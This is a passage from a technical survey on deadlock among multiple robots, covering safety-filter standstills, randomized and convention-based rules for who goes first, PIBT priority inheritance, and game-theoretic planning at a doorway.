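1. Neither filter intervenes. A robot's filter starts to act at a critical distance where its nominal speed equals its limit. At the start, this distance is 5 m for A and 2.8 m for B. Both critical distances shrink as the robots slow down, but the gap between the robots shrinks faster. It reaches A's critical distance after 4.4 seconds, when the robots are 3.4 m apart.
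2. A's filter reduces A's speed to the limit while B continues at its nominal speed. The gap reaches B's critical distance after 5.4 seconds, at 2.3 m.
3. Both filters are active, and both robots move at exactly $\gamma h/(4d)$. Their speeds are now equal even though their gains differ.

In the third phase, $h$ falls at exactly the permitted rate, so it decays as $e^{-\gamma t}$. Counting time from the moment when the robots are 2 m apart and $h = 3$, the distance is

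$$d(t) = \sqrt{1 + 3e^{-t}}$$

After 5 seconds $h$ is 0.02, and the robots are about 1.01 m apart, each creeping forward at about 0.005 m/s. After 10 seconds they are within a tenth of a millimetre of the limit. They never stop completely, but by then their motion is too slow to see.

A ends up 6.5 m short of its goal and B 8.5 m short, while their nominal controllers still command 0.65 and 0.43 m/s. Changing the gains moves the place where the robots stop, and changing $\gamma$ alters how quickly they get there. Neither change lets them pass, because both nominal velocities point along the line and the filter only shortens them, so neither robot moves sideways to get around the other.

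### Three robots in a triangle

The second theorem covers three robots with equal gains that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal straight across the centre and equally far away. All the filters become active at the same moment, so there are only two phases. The robots stay at the corners of a shrinking equilateral triangle whose centre does not move, and they stop when its sides are $D_s$ long. With $D_s = 1$ m, each robot stops 0.58 m from the centre.

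This deadlock is less delicate than the two-robot one, and the reason lies in how the filter's corrections add up.

### Deadlock as a balance of forces

The solution of a constrained optimisation problem satisfies a standard set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They attach a multiplier $\mu_{ij} \ge 0$ to each constraint, which is zero unless the solution lies right on the constraint's edge. For the safety filter they give

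$$u_i = \hat{u}_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i - p_j)$$

Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces. The nominal velocity pulls the robot towards its goal, and each neighbour at the edge of its constraint pushes the robot directly away, like a compressed spring. In a deadlock the pull and the pushes cancel. In the example, B's push cancels A's pull of 0.65 m/s, and A's push cancels B's pull of 0.43 m/s. Unlike the two ends of a real spring, the robots can push each other unequally, because each robot calculates the push on itself.

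The same equations imply that every deadlock lies on the boundary of the safe set, where any closer approach would violate the safety margin. A stationary robot approaches its neighbour at zero speed, so it is at the edge of its constraint only if the limit $\gamma h/(4d)$ is also zero, which means $h = 0$. If $h$ were positive for every neighbour, there would be no pushes and the robot would move at its nominal velocity. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved the corresponding result for a much broader class of systems and filters.

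A push from one neighbour can cancel the robot's pull toward its goal only if that pull points exactly at the neighbour, but pushes from two neighbours can cancel a pull in any direction between them. A robot in the triangle therefore stays put as long as its goal lies within that 60-degree range, and small errors in aim do not free it.

Three robots can also deadlock in a chain, with the middle one touching the safety margins of both others. This happens only if each end robot aims exactly at its one neighbour, which may be why Grover and colleagues saw only the triangle in their simulations and experiments.

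The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of robots. If it matters which robot occupies which place, three robots have 4 possible arrangements and four robots have 18. The paper's lower bound, $\tfrac{1}{2}(N+1)(N-1)!$, is nearly two million for ten robots. The detailed analysis covers groups of up to three robots.

### Which standstills last

A standstill is stable if robots return to it after a small disturbance. It is a saddle if they approach it from some directions but drift away in others. Mestres and colleagues showed that, for systems that move in a plane, a bounded unsafe region such as a pillar creates $2l - 1$ unwanted standstills for some whole number $l$, and $l$ of them are saddles. There is therefore always at least one saddle, and if there are three standstills, one is not a saddle. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable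 Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) had already shown that stable standstills can appear even in a simple linear system with one convex unsafe region.

The two-robot deadlock in open space is a saddle point. Suppose both gains in the example are 0.1 per second and the robots are standing 1 m apart, slightly out of line with their goals. The filter does not restrict sideways motion, so the misalignment grows about fourfold each second. An error of 1 degree grows to 90 degrees in about 3.4 seconds, and the robots drive apart soon afterwards. Ordinary sensor noise should therefore free them.

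The 1.1 m doorway prevents this escape. A nudge slides the robots at most 5 cm sideways before they rest against opposite sides of the frame. The frame then supplies the second push, which makes the standstill stable.

Adding random noise to the controls is a common remedy for deadlock, but the safety filter that caused the deadlock takes over again after each disturbance. The disturbance grows if the standstill is a saddle point, but dies away if the standstill is stable. Grover and colleagues warn that robots may fall back into deadlock and that the noise itself can break the safety margin. Switching to an equivalent barrier function for the same safe set does not help either. According to *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024), the unwanted standstills and their stability stay the same.

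Changing what each agent calculates can help prevent stalling. Jankovic and Santillo ran 100 random simulations of each of several policies, with five agents and a stationary obstacle. The policies in which an agent optimises only its own motion lacked liveness. In the best decentralised policy, the predictor-corrector, each agent solves the optimisation problem for all the agents. It sets the others' nominal accelerations to zero because it does not know them. It then compares the accelerations it predicted with those it observes, and corrects for the difference at the next step. This policy performed as well as a central controller with full information.

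Jankovic, Santillo and Wang (2023), in *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers*, studied two agents at an intersection and traced the difference to stability. Only the policies with unstable standstills avoided gridlock. If a standstill is unstable, any small difference between the agents grows until one of them goes first. Sinhmar and colleagues build a controller that uses this effect by making indecision unstable.

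### Rotating out of a deadlock

Grover and colleagues prefer to let the deadlock happen and then resolve it with a guarantee. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The robots use the ordinary filter until their velocities have dropped almost to zero while they are still away from their goals.
2. They circle around their common midpoint, keeping exactly $D_s$ apart, until they have swapped places.
3. They switch to their nominal controllers and drive to their goals.

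The proof shows that the distance between the robots never shrinks during the last step, so they cannot return to the deadlock. It requires the goals to be more than $D_s$ apart, since otherwise the robots could not both be at their goals safely.

The researchers tested the procedure on Khepera 4 robots, small wheeled machines that cannot move sideways. Two of these robots deadlock only if they face each other in perfect alignment. Sensor noise made that hard to arrange, so the researchers treated the robots' starting positions as a deadlock. Three robots deadlocked on their own, and the procedure brought them to their goals. These results match the theory that small disturbances break a two-robot deadlock but not the triangle formed by three deadlocked robots.

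The procedure covers two robots, and three in the triangular arrangement. It also needs floor space. Two robots, each 1 m across, sweep out a disc 2 m wide as they circle their midpoint, which does not fit in a doorway 1.1 m wide. One robot would have to back out first, and the procedure does not determine which.

### Turning aside before the deadlock

When a single neighbour blocks a robot, the robot can stop only if the pull towards its goal and the neighbour's push lie on one line. To prevent this standstill, Reis and colleagues added a second barrier that keeps the pull and push out of line by temporarily rotating the robot's goal. The rotation also affects robots in no danger of deadlock, so they begin detours earlier than necessary.

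Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, switch this mechanism on only when it seems necessary. Each robot computes a risk score $R_i$, which rises as its neighbours get closer and as $h$ falls faster. A smooth switch converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t(R_i - c)}}$$

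The designer sets $t$ and $c$. Near 0 the robot drives to its real goal, and near 1 it follows the rotated goal. If the pull and the push are already perfectly aligned, the optimisation may have no solution. The robot then stops and rotates its virtual goal at a constant rate.

In a simulation, four robots started on the sides of a square area and had to swap places. With an ordinary filter, they stalled after about 70 time steps. The method of Reis and colleagues got them to their goals, and the new method got them there sooner. With up to 12 robots, the new method also left them closer to their goals after 500 steps. In a physical test, four wheeled robots swapped places around a fifth that stood still in the middle.

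The theorem is meant to guarantee deadlock-free motion for the whole group, but the proof considers the push from only one neighbour at a time. As the triangle shows, two neighbours can hold a robot in place without any alignment, so for larger groups the simulations are better evidence than the theorem. The risk score is also an average over all the other robots, so two robots that meet far from the rest of their team could get a low score while deadlocked with each other.

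Other methods keep the goal fixed and change the robots' speeds. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) and *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* do this when robots meet nearly symmetrically.

### A filter with preferences about yielding

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) build the passing order into the optimisation. Their robots drive along fixed straight corridors that cross at a conflict zone, and the controller chooses only their accelerations. The barrier allows at most one robot's centre in the zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances.

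The controller minimises a weighted sum of two costs. One is the usual departure from the nominal commands. The other depends on a yielding matrix, a table of numbers $q_{ij}$ that describes how each pair of robots should give way. For two robots with accelerations $u_1$ and $u_2$, it is, up to a constant,

$$(q_{12} + q_{21})\,u_1 u_2 + u_m (q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2)$$

where $u_m$ is the strongest braking, a negative number. If $q_{12}$ is smaller than $q_{21}$, the second term is lower when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to yield.

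A deadlock in which every robot is stationary and none has cleared the zone is impossible under two conditions. Every nominal controller must command forward acceleration when all the robots are stationary. There must also be at least one robot $k$ to which all the others yield, meaning that $q_{kj}$ is positive and larger than $q_{jk}$ for every other robot $j$. At zero speed, accelerating does not immediately change the barrier, so the barrier cannot stop robot $k$ from accelerating, and the costs give it a positive acceleration. This rules out a permanent standstill, though the robots might still start and stop repeatedly.

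In simulations with two robots, swapping the numbers in the matrix reversed the passing order. The matrix sets a preference, so the order can change with circumstances. When the robot with priority failed 10 m from the centre and braked to a halt, the other robot went through first. When it failed inside the zone, the other robot waited at the edge.

### What each robot must know

These methods remove deadlocks by adding information or by fixing something in advance.

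| Method | Information needed while driving | Settled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | Positions of the other robots | Safety margin, $\gamma$ and equal shares |
| Rotation, Grover and colleagues | Positions, and recognition that the group is deadlocked | Direction of rotation |
| Predictor-corrector, Jankovic and Santillo | Positions, velocities and observed accelerations | The same barrier for everyone |
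| Risk-based switch, Zhang and colleagues | Positions and velocities of all the others | Switch settings and the rotation used in a tie |
| Yielding matrix, Rostomyan and colleagues | Every robot's state and nominal command, collected by one controller | The matrix and the corridors |

The basic filter needs less information than ORCA because it doesn't need the neighbours' velocities. The rotation and the risk-based switch can run on each robot separately, but researchers tested them in easier conditions than driving among strangers. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a motion-capture system that broadcast the robots' positions over a local network.

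The yielding matrix has a strong guarantee against standstills, but the controller that uses it is centralised. Each robot could instead solve the same problem itself, but the robots would need to share their states and nominal commands and hold identical copies of the matrix. Companies whose robots share a space would need to agree beforehand on which robots yield to which.

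## Rules for who goes first: chance, conventions and priorities

Robots that have not agreed on a passing order in advance must decide who goes first when they meet. Around 1980, computer scientists proved that identical machines in identical situations cannot take different roles unless their programs make random choices. A rule for who goes first must therefore use some difference between the robots, such as the result of a coin toss, a slightly higher speed or a serial number.

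### Why identical robots act alike

The problem first came up in computer networks. Angluin proved in 1980 that computers linked in a ring cannot choose one of themselves as leader if they start without distinct identities, according to lecture notes on *Leader election*. Another set of notes, *Leader Election*, gives the proof for computers that work in step. They all start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they also finish in the same state. If one computer ever declared itself leader, all the others would do so at the same moment.

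Lehmann and Rabin, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), reached a similar result for the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing resources. The philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and waits forever. As *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* describes the result, no program without random choices can guarantee freedom from deadlock if all the philosophers run the same program and nobody coordinates them. This assumes that the program has to work whatever the timing of their actions, as long as everyone keeps getting turns.

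The same argument works for the doorway. Robots A and B run the same program, which makes no random choices. They face each other across the doorway, and rotating the scene 180 degrees about the middle of the doorway would swap their positions. They have the same speed and the same contents in memory, their clocks are synchronized, and their sensors make no errors.

1. At the first tick, both robots observe the same thing, which is a doorway some distance ahead and another robot beyond it.
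2. Both programs receive the same input and hold the same memory, so they compute the same command. If the robots can exchange messages, they also send and receive identical ones.
3. Both robots carry out the command. At the next tick, a half-turn of the plan still puts each robot where the other one is, and their memories still match, so the argument starts again from step 1.

If robots A and B calculate and communicate alike, B is in the middle of the doorway whenever A is. A program that always prevents collisions must therefore keep both robots out permanently. Better calculation or a radio link doesn't help, because both robots would still act alike.

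Real robots never match exactly, since one wheel slips or one camera lags by a few milliseconds. The proof doesn't cover such cases, but a small difference decides which robot goes first only if the program amplifies it. In the 1.1 m doorway, ORCA and the safety filter instead stop both robots, whichever one started slightly ahead.

### Tossing a coin

Lehmann and Rabin's remedy was to let the philosophers choose at random. Lynch, Saias and Segala, in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* (1994), write out the method for a general set of processes. In the terms of the puzzle, a hungry philosopher does the following:

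1. Toss a coin to choose the left or the right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free and pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, pick it up too and eat. If not, put the first fork down and toss again.

Somebody eventually eats with probability 1. Lynch and colleagues also bounded the wait, assuming that a hungry philosopher never goes more than one time unit without a chance to act. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, which is software that checks probabilistic systems, reports their result. If anyone is hungry, the probability that somebody starts to eat within 13 time units is at least 1/8. If nobody does, the same bound applies to the next 13 units, so the average wait is at most 104 units.

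A simpler rule is enough for two robots at a doorway. In each round, each robot drives forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits. The four possible outcomes (only A goes, only B goes, both go, or neither goes) are equally likely, so each round has a 1/2 chance of exactly one robot going. Settling the order therefore takes two rounds on average, including the successful one. The number of rounds has no upper limit, but the chance that the order is still unsettled after ten is 1 in 1,024.

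If $n$ robots compete and each goes with probability $p$, exactly one goes with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. This is highest when $p = 1/n$, where it equals

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $n$ robots are waiting and each tries to go with probability $1/n$ in each round, the chance that exactly one goes is 0.5 for two robots, 0.42 for four and 0.39 for ten, and it falls towards $1/e$, or about 0.37, as $n$ grows. The average wait for the first robot to go therefore stays below 2.72 rounds however many robots there are. The others then compete for the next place, and four robots need about 7.6 rounds on average to all get through.

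These figures assume every robot knows how many are competing. If ten robots each went with probability 1/2, exactly one would go in fewer than 1% of rounds, and the average wait would be about 100 rounds. A round has to last long enough for each robot to see what the others did and to stop if two moved. If that takes 1 second, two robots spend an average of 2 seconds deciding who goes first through a doorway that each needs for 1 second.

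Chance protects a robot from starvation fairly well. In the earlier example, a lone robot on the right of the doorway yielded to 60 robots arriving from the left. If a coin toss decided each contest, the lone robot would win with probability 1/2 each time, so it would yield only once on average before going through.

A coin toss decides what a robot does for a whole round, whereas some designers add random noise to a robot's controls at every step. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* compares a safety filter that uses such noise with other methods for two simulated robots at a doorway. The noise prevented deadlock, but the robots strayed from their preferred paths by 1.87 m on average, compared with 0.09 m for the paper's controller.

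Random rules can also stop working when the layout changes. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* considers arrangements of philosophers and forks other than a ring, and shows that both of Lehmann and Rabin's random algorithms fail in most of them. A coin-tossing rule that works at one doorway may therefore need a new proof for a building where several doorways interact.

### Conventions

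A convention takes no time when agents meet, because they adopted it beforehand. "Keep right" settles only which side two robots pass on. To settle who goes first through a doorway, a convention must refer to a difference between the robots. "Whoever is leaving the room goes first" does this, but it gives no answer if the door connects two similar rooms.

"First come, first served" depends on arrival times, which robots may judge differently. If two robots arrive 0.05 seconds apart and each can misjudge the other's arrival by 0.1 seconds, both may conclude that they were first.

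Road traffic uses conventions to decide who goes first. Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated driverless cars at a four-way junction without traffic lights, using Japanese rules, in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*. A car gives way first to any car already in the junction, then to a car on its left, and then to one that is significantly closer. In Australia, a car gives way to a car on its right instead.

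Suppose that car A meets car B at a right angle, with B on A's left. A is then on B's right. If both cars follow the Japanese rule, A waits and B goes. If both follow the Australian rule, B waits and A goes. Two cars with different rules get one of two bad results:

- A follows the Japanese rule and B the Australian one. Each finds the other on the side to which it must yield, so both wait.
- A follows the Australian rule and B the Japanese one. Neither finds anyone on that side, so both go.

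A rule that everyone shares can still cause deadlock. With three cars at the junction, one has an empty road on its left. It goes first, which frees the car that was waiting for it, and then the third. With four cars, each waits for the car on its left, so none can go. The waits form a closed loop called a wait-for cycle, the circular wait that Coffman and colleagues listed among the conditions for deadlock.

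Pruekprasert and colleagues, citing Lehmann and Rabin, use randomness to break the cycle. When all the cars have stopped, a car that detects the standstill may accelerate with probability 0.25, the best value when four cars compete.

They also tested what happens when cars disagree about who has priority. Each car has its own priority ranking and uses it to predict how the others will accelerate. If the predictions are wrong, most cars switch to the ranking that best explains what they have seen. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each mix of cars from a standing start and another 1,000 with the cars already moving. The table gives the results for moving cars.

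| Cars at the junction | Runs with a collision | Runs with conflicting cars inside together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that follow the rules | 0% | 0.5% | 5.5 s |
| Three that follow the rules and one that never yields priority | 0% | 1.4% | 5.1 s |
| Four that each start by assuming priority but may give way | 0% | 9.4% | 5.6 s |
| Three that start by assuming priority and one that accelerates at random | 1.1% | 14.3% | 7.6 s |

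A single selfish car shortened the average trip. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that it forces its way through, leaving three cars that the rules can clearly order. The lack of collisions in the first three rows is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulated cars could brake at 50 m/s², several times harder than a real car can.

### Making a small speed difference larger

The controller in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* imitates how people slightly change pace to settle who goes through a door first. It keeps each robot on its path and, if an encounter is too symmetrical, increases the difference between the robots' speeds.

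The check uses a liveness function, which is the angle between the line from A to B and A's velocity relative to B:

$$\ell = \arccos \frac{(p_B - p_A) \cdot (v_A - v_B)}{\lVert p_B - p_A \rVert \, \lVert v_A - v_B \rVert}$$

An angle of zero means the robots will reach the same point at the same time if neither changes its velocity. The larger the angle, the more clearly one of them will arrive first.

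The next question is how much faster one robot has to be. Two robots of length $l$ approach a crossing point, both at distance $d$ from it and at nearly the same speed $v$, with a difference of at most $\epsilon$. The first robot has to travel $d + l$, so that its tail clears the point, in the time that the other takes to travel $d$. If the first robot multiplies its speed by $\zeta$, this requires

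$$\zeta \ge \left(1 + \frac{l}{d}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{v}\right)$$

For robots half a metre long with almost equal speeds, a 10% speed increase is enough at 5 m from the crossing, and 50% is enough at 1 m. At half a metre, one robot must speed up or slow down by a factor of at least 2. Closer robots need an even larger factor, so the rule works only if they apply it in time.

The factor $\zeta$ also determines when a meeting counts as too symmetrical. If two robots approach a crossing at right angles from equal distances, and one is $\zeta$ times as fast as the other, the liveness function equals $45° - \arctan(1/\zeta)$. This is zero when the speeds are equal. At $\zeta = 2$ it is about 18 degrees (0.3 radians), and the controller treats any smaller value as a possible deadlock. For meetings at other angles, the controller first converts the velocities to those of an equivalent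 right-angled meeting.

When a meeting fails the test, the robots move to the nearest pair of speeds in which one is at least twice the other. If A drives at 1.0 m/s and B at 0.9 m/s, the nearest such pair is 1.16 m/s for A and 0.58 m/s for B. The robot that was slightly faster goes first. If a person is involved, the robot makes the whole adjustment, so a robot at 0.9 m/s that meets someone walking at 1.0 m/s slows to 0.5 m/s.

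If both robots are driving at exactly 1.0 m/s, the pairs (1.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2) are equally near their current speeds, and the rule can't choose between them. The researchers then use an auction, run by a central program, in which the robots bid for their places in the order. They expect exact ties to be rare, but in a near-tie, if each robot misjudges the other's speed by more than the real difference, both may conclude that they are the faster one and speed up. The researchers leave such sensor errors to future work.

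### Tests of the speed rule

The researchers tried the controller on small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot. In one set of five doorway trials with two cars at various speeds, only the three in which one car was at least twice as fast as the other succeeded. That agrees with the theory, though five trials are very few. In a separate simulator with learned driving policies, the same speed scaling gave success rates of 76% at a doorway and 96% at an intersection. The researchers attribute the failures to randomness in those policies.

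In demonstrations, the Jackal slowed down to follow a person through a doorway and sped up at an intersection when the person hesitated. With a standard planner, the robot hit the person in the doorway and stopped in front of them at the intersection.

In simulations with two robots at a doorway, an intersection and a hallway, the controller had no collisions or deadlocks. Three methods that had no way to resolve deadlocks got stuck every time. Most methods that could resolve deadlocks also avoided both collisions and deadlocks, so the controller's advantage over them was mainly smoother motion. The robots' times to their goals differed by only about 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes one robot half as fast as the other near the doorway.

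*LIVEPOINT* applies the same test to two simulated four-propeller drones, which observe their surroundings as clouds of points. Both drones reached their goals in all 50 runs at a doorway 0.3 m wide and all 50 at an intersection. At the doorway, the first drone took 9.1 seconds and the second took 11.7, which is closer to what the speed rule would suggest. When the researchers switched off the speed adjustment, the drones collided in every run.

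The 50 runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Every method either succeeded in all 50 runs of a scenario or failed in all 50, so the runs probably differed little. The simulator also updated drone 1 before drone 2 in each 0.04-second cycle, so the drones were never in exactly the same situation. This fixed order may partly explain why drone 2 was the one that slowed down.

In both papers' doorway tests, the robots approached from the same side of the wall. If two robots approach from opposite sides and A speeds up to go through first, B is right in front of it when it comes out, and the two still have to pass each other. The speed rule settles the order, but the robots also need a convention about which side to pass on.

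### Priorities that pass from robot to robot

Larger groups often use numerical priorities. Each robot has a different number, and the robot with the highest number chooses its move first. Robots can still get stuck under this rule. Suppose a high-priority robot needs the place where a low-priority robot is standing, and the low-priority robot could make way only by moving to a place that a medium-priority robot has already claimed. Then neither the low-priority robot nor the high-priority robot can move.

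*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) solves this with a technique from real-time computing. A blocking robot temporarily takes on the priority of the robot it blocks. The algorithm, PIBT, works on a grid or network of cells. In each time step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay, but two robots can't share a cell or swap places directly.

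In PIBT, each robot has a different tie-breaker, a number between 0 and 1. Its priority rises by 1 in each step and drops back to the tie-breaker when the robot reaches its goal. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to PIBT because the tie-breakers differ. Robots could get them from random draws or serial numbers.

In the following grid, A's goal is cell 2, B's is cell 3 and C's is cell 5. A has the highest priority, followed by B and then C.

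| Cell 1: robot A | Cell 2: robot B | Cell 3: robot C |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4: empty | Cell 5: empty | Wall |

B is waiting for C to leave cell 3, and C can reach its goal only through cell 2, where B is. The two form a wait-for cycle, with A waiting behind B. The first time step goes as follows:

1. A requests cell 2. B is there and has not chosen a move yet, so B inherits A's priority and chooses next.
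2. B requests cell 3, its goal. C is there, so C inherits the priority in turn.
3. C has nowhere to go. A has reserved cell 2, and B has reserved C's own cell. C reports failure to B and stays where it is.
4. B tries its other options. A has reserved cell 2, and moving to cell 1 would mean swapping places with A. Cell 5 is empty, so B reserves it and reports success to A.
5. A moves to cell 2 and B moves to cell 5.

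Step 3 is the backtracking in the algorithm's name. The request travels down the chain of robots, and the answer travels back up.

If the wall were an open cell 6, the same requests would let C move down into it, B into cell 3 and A into cell 2, all in the first step. C would reach cell 5 in the second step, and all three robots would then be at their goals.

### How a cycle turns into motion

Inheritance can also resolve the wait-for cycle of the four cars. Suppose robots A, B, C and D fill a block of four cells, and each needs the next cell clockwise. A has the highest priority and requests B's cell. B inherits A's priority and requests C's cell, and C inherits it in turn and requests D's. D then requests A's cell, which is available because A has already reserved B's. D reports success, the report passes back to A, and all four robots move one cell clockwise at the same time.

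Such a rotation requires accurate timing. Okumura and colleagues therefore also describe a version that forbids rotations, which needs at least one empty cell.

### The guarantee and where it fails

Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop that passes through no cell twice. The robot with the highest priority always gets the cell it asks for, because the robots it pushes can move along the loop until one finds an empty cell or reaches the cell that the highest-priority robot is leaving. The highest-priority robot therefore goes straight to its goal. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest priority.

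The total time is at most the number of robots multiplied by the shortest-path distance between the two cells farthest apart. For ten robots on an open grid of 20 by 20 cells, that is 10 × 38 = 380 steps. The guarantee holds even if the grid is full.

In the small grid with the wall, cells 2 and 3 are not on a loop, because cell 3 is a dead end. A reaches its goal in the first step, and its priority drops. B now has the highest priority, so in the second step it requests cell 2 and pushes A back to cell 1, which returns all three robots to where they started. In the third step, B requests cell 3 again. C cannot leave that cell because its only exit is B's cell, and B's next best choice is to stay. B will have a higher priority than C until B reaches cell 3, so the robots never move again.

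Fujitani, Yamauchi and colleagues (2022), in *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance*, note that warehouses have many such dead ends, for example at shelves and loading bays. In their version, a robot in a dead end whose destination is elsewhere temporarily gets a higher priority than any normal one. In the example, C would then push B aside and leave. The method also forbids robots to enter a dead end unless their destination is there, and it assumes that no task begins and ends in the same dead end.

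PIBT guarantees that every robot eventually reaches its goal, but not that all robots will be at their goals at the same time. This suits a warehouse, where robots keep getting new tasks. If each robot has only one goal, a robot that has arrived may have to move again to let others through, and Okumura and colleagues observed livelock in their experiments. To fix this, they run PIBT for a while and then pass the remaining problem to a different planner, much as some learned systems hand a jam to a local joint planner.

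PIBT can also produce arbitrarily bad plans, because the robot with the highest priority takes its best step even if this delays all the others, according to *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025). But it is very fast. Okumura and colleagues tested it on standard maps, with up to 1,000 robots in most cases, and it solved large problems that other common methods could not, although almost none of those maps met the condition for the guarantee.

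### PIBT on real robots

PIBT doesn't need a central computer. Two robots have to coordinate only if they are within two cells of each other, though chains of such pairs can link a larger group. Each robot receives at most one request and sends at most one answer per step, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the size of the group. Every robot in the group must use the same protocol, know which robots belong to the group before the step begins, and move in sync with the others.

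Most wheeled robots also have to turn before they can drive in a new direction. PIBT assumes that a robot that accepts a request leaves its cell in the same step, but a robot that has to turn first stays there for at least one more. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) describes how this leads to deadlocks, livelocks and robots that keep pushing each other off their goals. The paper's version of PIBT separates the request for a cell from the move into it. It also looks for patterns in which two robots block each other and makes one of them give way, and it uses the history of pushes to detect livelock. It solved problems with up to 1,000 robots within seconds, and it also ran on TurtleBot4s, which are small wheeled research robots.

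## Planning as a game: several equilibria and the cost of selfishness

Conventions and priorities determine which robot should go first. With a game-theoretic planner, each robot instead pursues its own goal and assumes the others will do the same. The planner looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which each robot's plan is its best response to the others. There is usually more than one equilibrium, and robots that pick different ones can collide even though each has planned sensibly.

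### The doorway as a game of chicken

Suppose robots A and B reach the doorway together, and each can either go or wait. The robot that passes first has a cost of 0, and the other has a cost of 1 for the second it loses. If both wait, each has a cost of 2, because they have lost time and still have to settle the order. If both go, they collide and each has a cost of 10. The table gives A's cost, then B's.

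| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. It is an equilibrium for A to go and B to wait, because A would raise its cost from 0 to 2 by waiting, and B would raise its cost from 1 to 10 by going. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for B to go and A to wait. In both cases the total cost is 1, the lowest possible. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either robot could cut its cost from 2 to 0 by going. Both going is not an equilibrium either, because either robot could cut its cost from 10 to 1 by waiting.

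These two equilibria are pure, meaning that each robot makes a definite choice. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the robots choose at random. If B goes with probability $p$, A's expected costs are

$$\text{go: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$$

A has a reason to randomise only if going and yielding have the same expected cost, since otherwise it would always choose the option with the lower expected cost. Setting $10p = 2 - p$ gives $p = 2/11$, or about 18%. The costs are symmetric, so A also goes with probability 2/11.

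Both robots then wait 67% of the time, exactly one goes 30% of the time, and they collide 3% of the time. The expected total cost is $40/11$, or about 3.6, compared with a best possible total of 1. Raising the collision cost makes standstills more common. If a collision cost each robot 100, both would wait 96% of the time.

Identical robots in mirror-image positions end up in the mixed equilibrium, the only one that treats them alike. Its expected total cost is 3.64, and selfishness adds very little to that. If both robots wanted the lowest total cost but still had to choose independently with the same probability, the best probability would be 3/22 and the expected total about 3.59. Almost all of the loss comes from the robots' inability to take different roles.

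### How planners find an equilibrium

A real robot chooses a whole trajectory for the next few seconds, so an equilibrium is a set of trajectories, one per agent. Most planners compute only a local equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by slightly changing its trajectory.

The simplest method is iterated best response. The planner finds the best trajectory for one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no trajectory changes. *A Data Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (2026) contrasts this with solving for all the trajectories at once.

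Suppose the planner starts with both robots waiting at the doorway. If it updates A first, A switches to going, B's best reply is to keep waiting, and the calculation ends with A going first. If it updates B first, B goes first. If it updates both at the same time, both switch to going, then back to waiting, and so on forever. Letting the update order decide who goes first is harmless when one computer plans for both robots, but if each robot runs the calculation itself and updates its own trajectory first, each will plan to go first.

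In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own cost whenever that agent alone changes its plan. The doorway game has a potential of 0 if exactly one robot goes, 2 if both wait and 9 if both go. When A switches from waiting to going while B waits, A's cost and the potential both fall by 2. Every minimum of the potential is an equilibrium, so the planner can find an equilibrium by solving one optimisation problem instead of one for each agent.

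*MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) uses this for robots whose costs depend only on their own trajectories and that affect each other only through shared constraints, such as a minimum distance. The potential is then the sum of the robots' costs. Minimising it doesn't determine which robot goes first at the doorway, because the potential is 0 for either order.

Other planners solve the equations for all the agents together. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019), in *ALGAMES*, write down the conditions that each car's best trajectory must satisfy, which resemble the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for safety filters. The solver then works as follows:

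1. It starts from a guess, usually the motion that would result if nobody steered or accelerated.
2. It uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear approximations, to find trajectories that satisfy every car's conditions and the laws of motion.
3. If the trajectories violate a constraint, such as the minimum distance between cars, it raises the penalty for doing so and returns to step 2.

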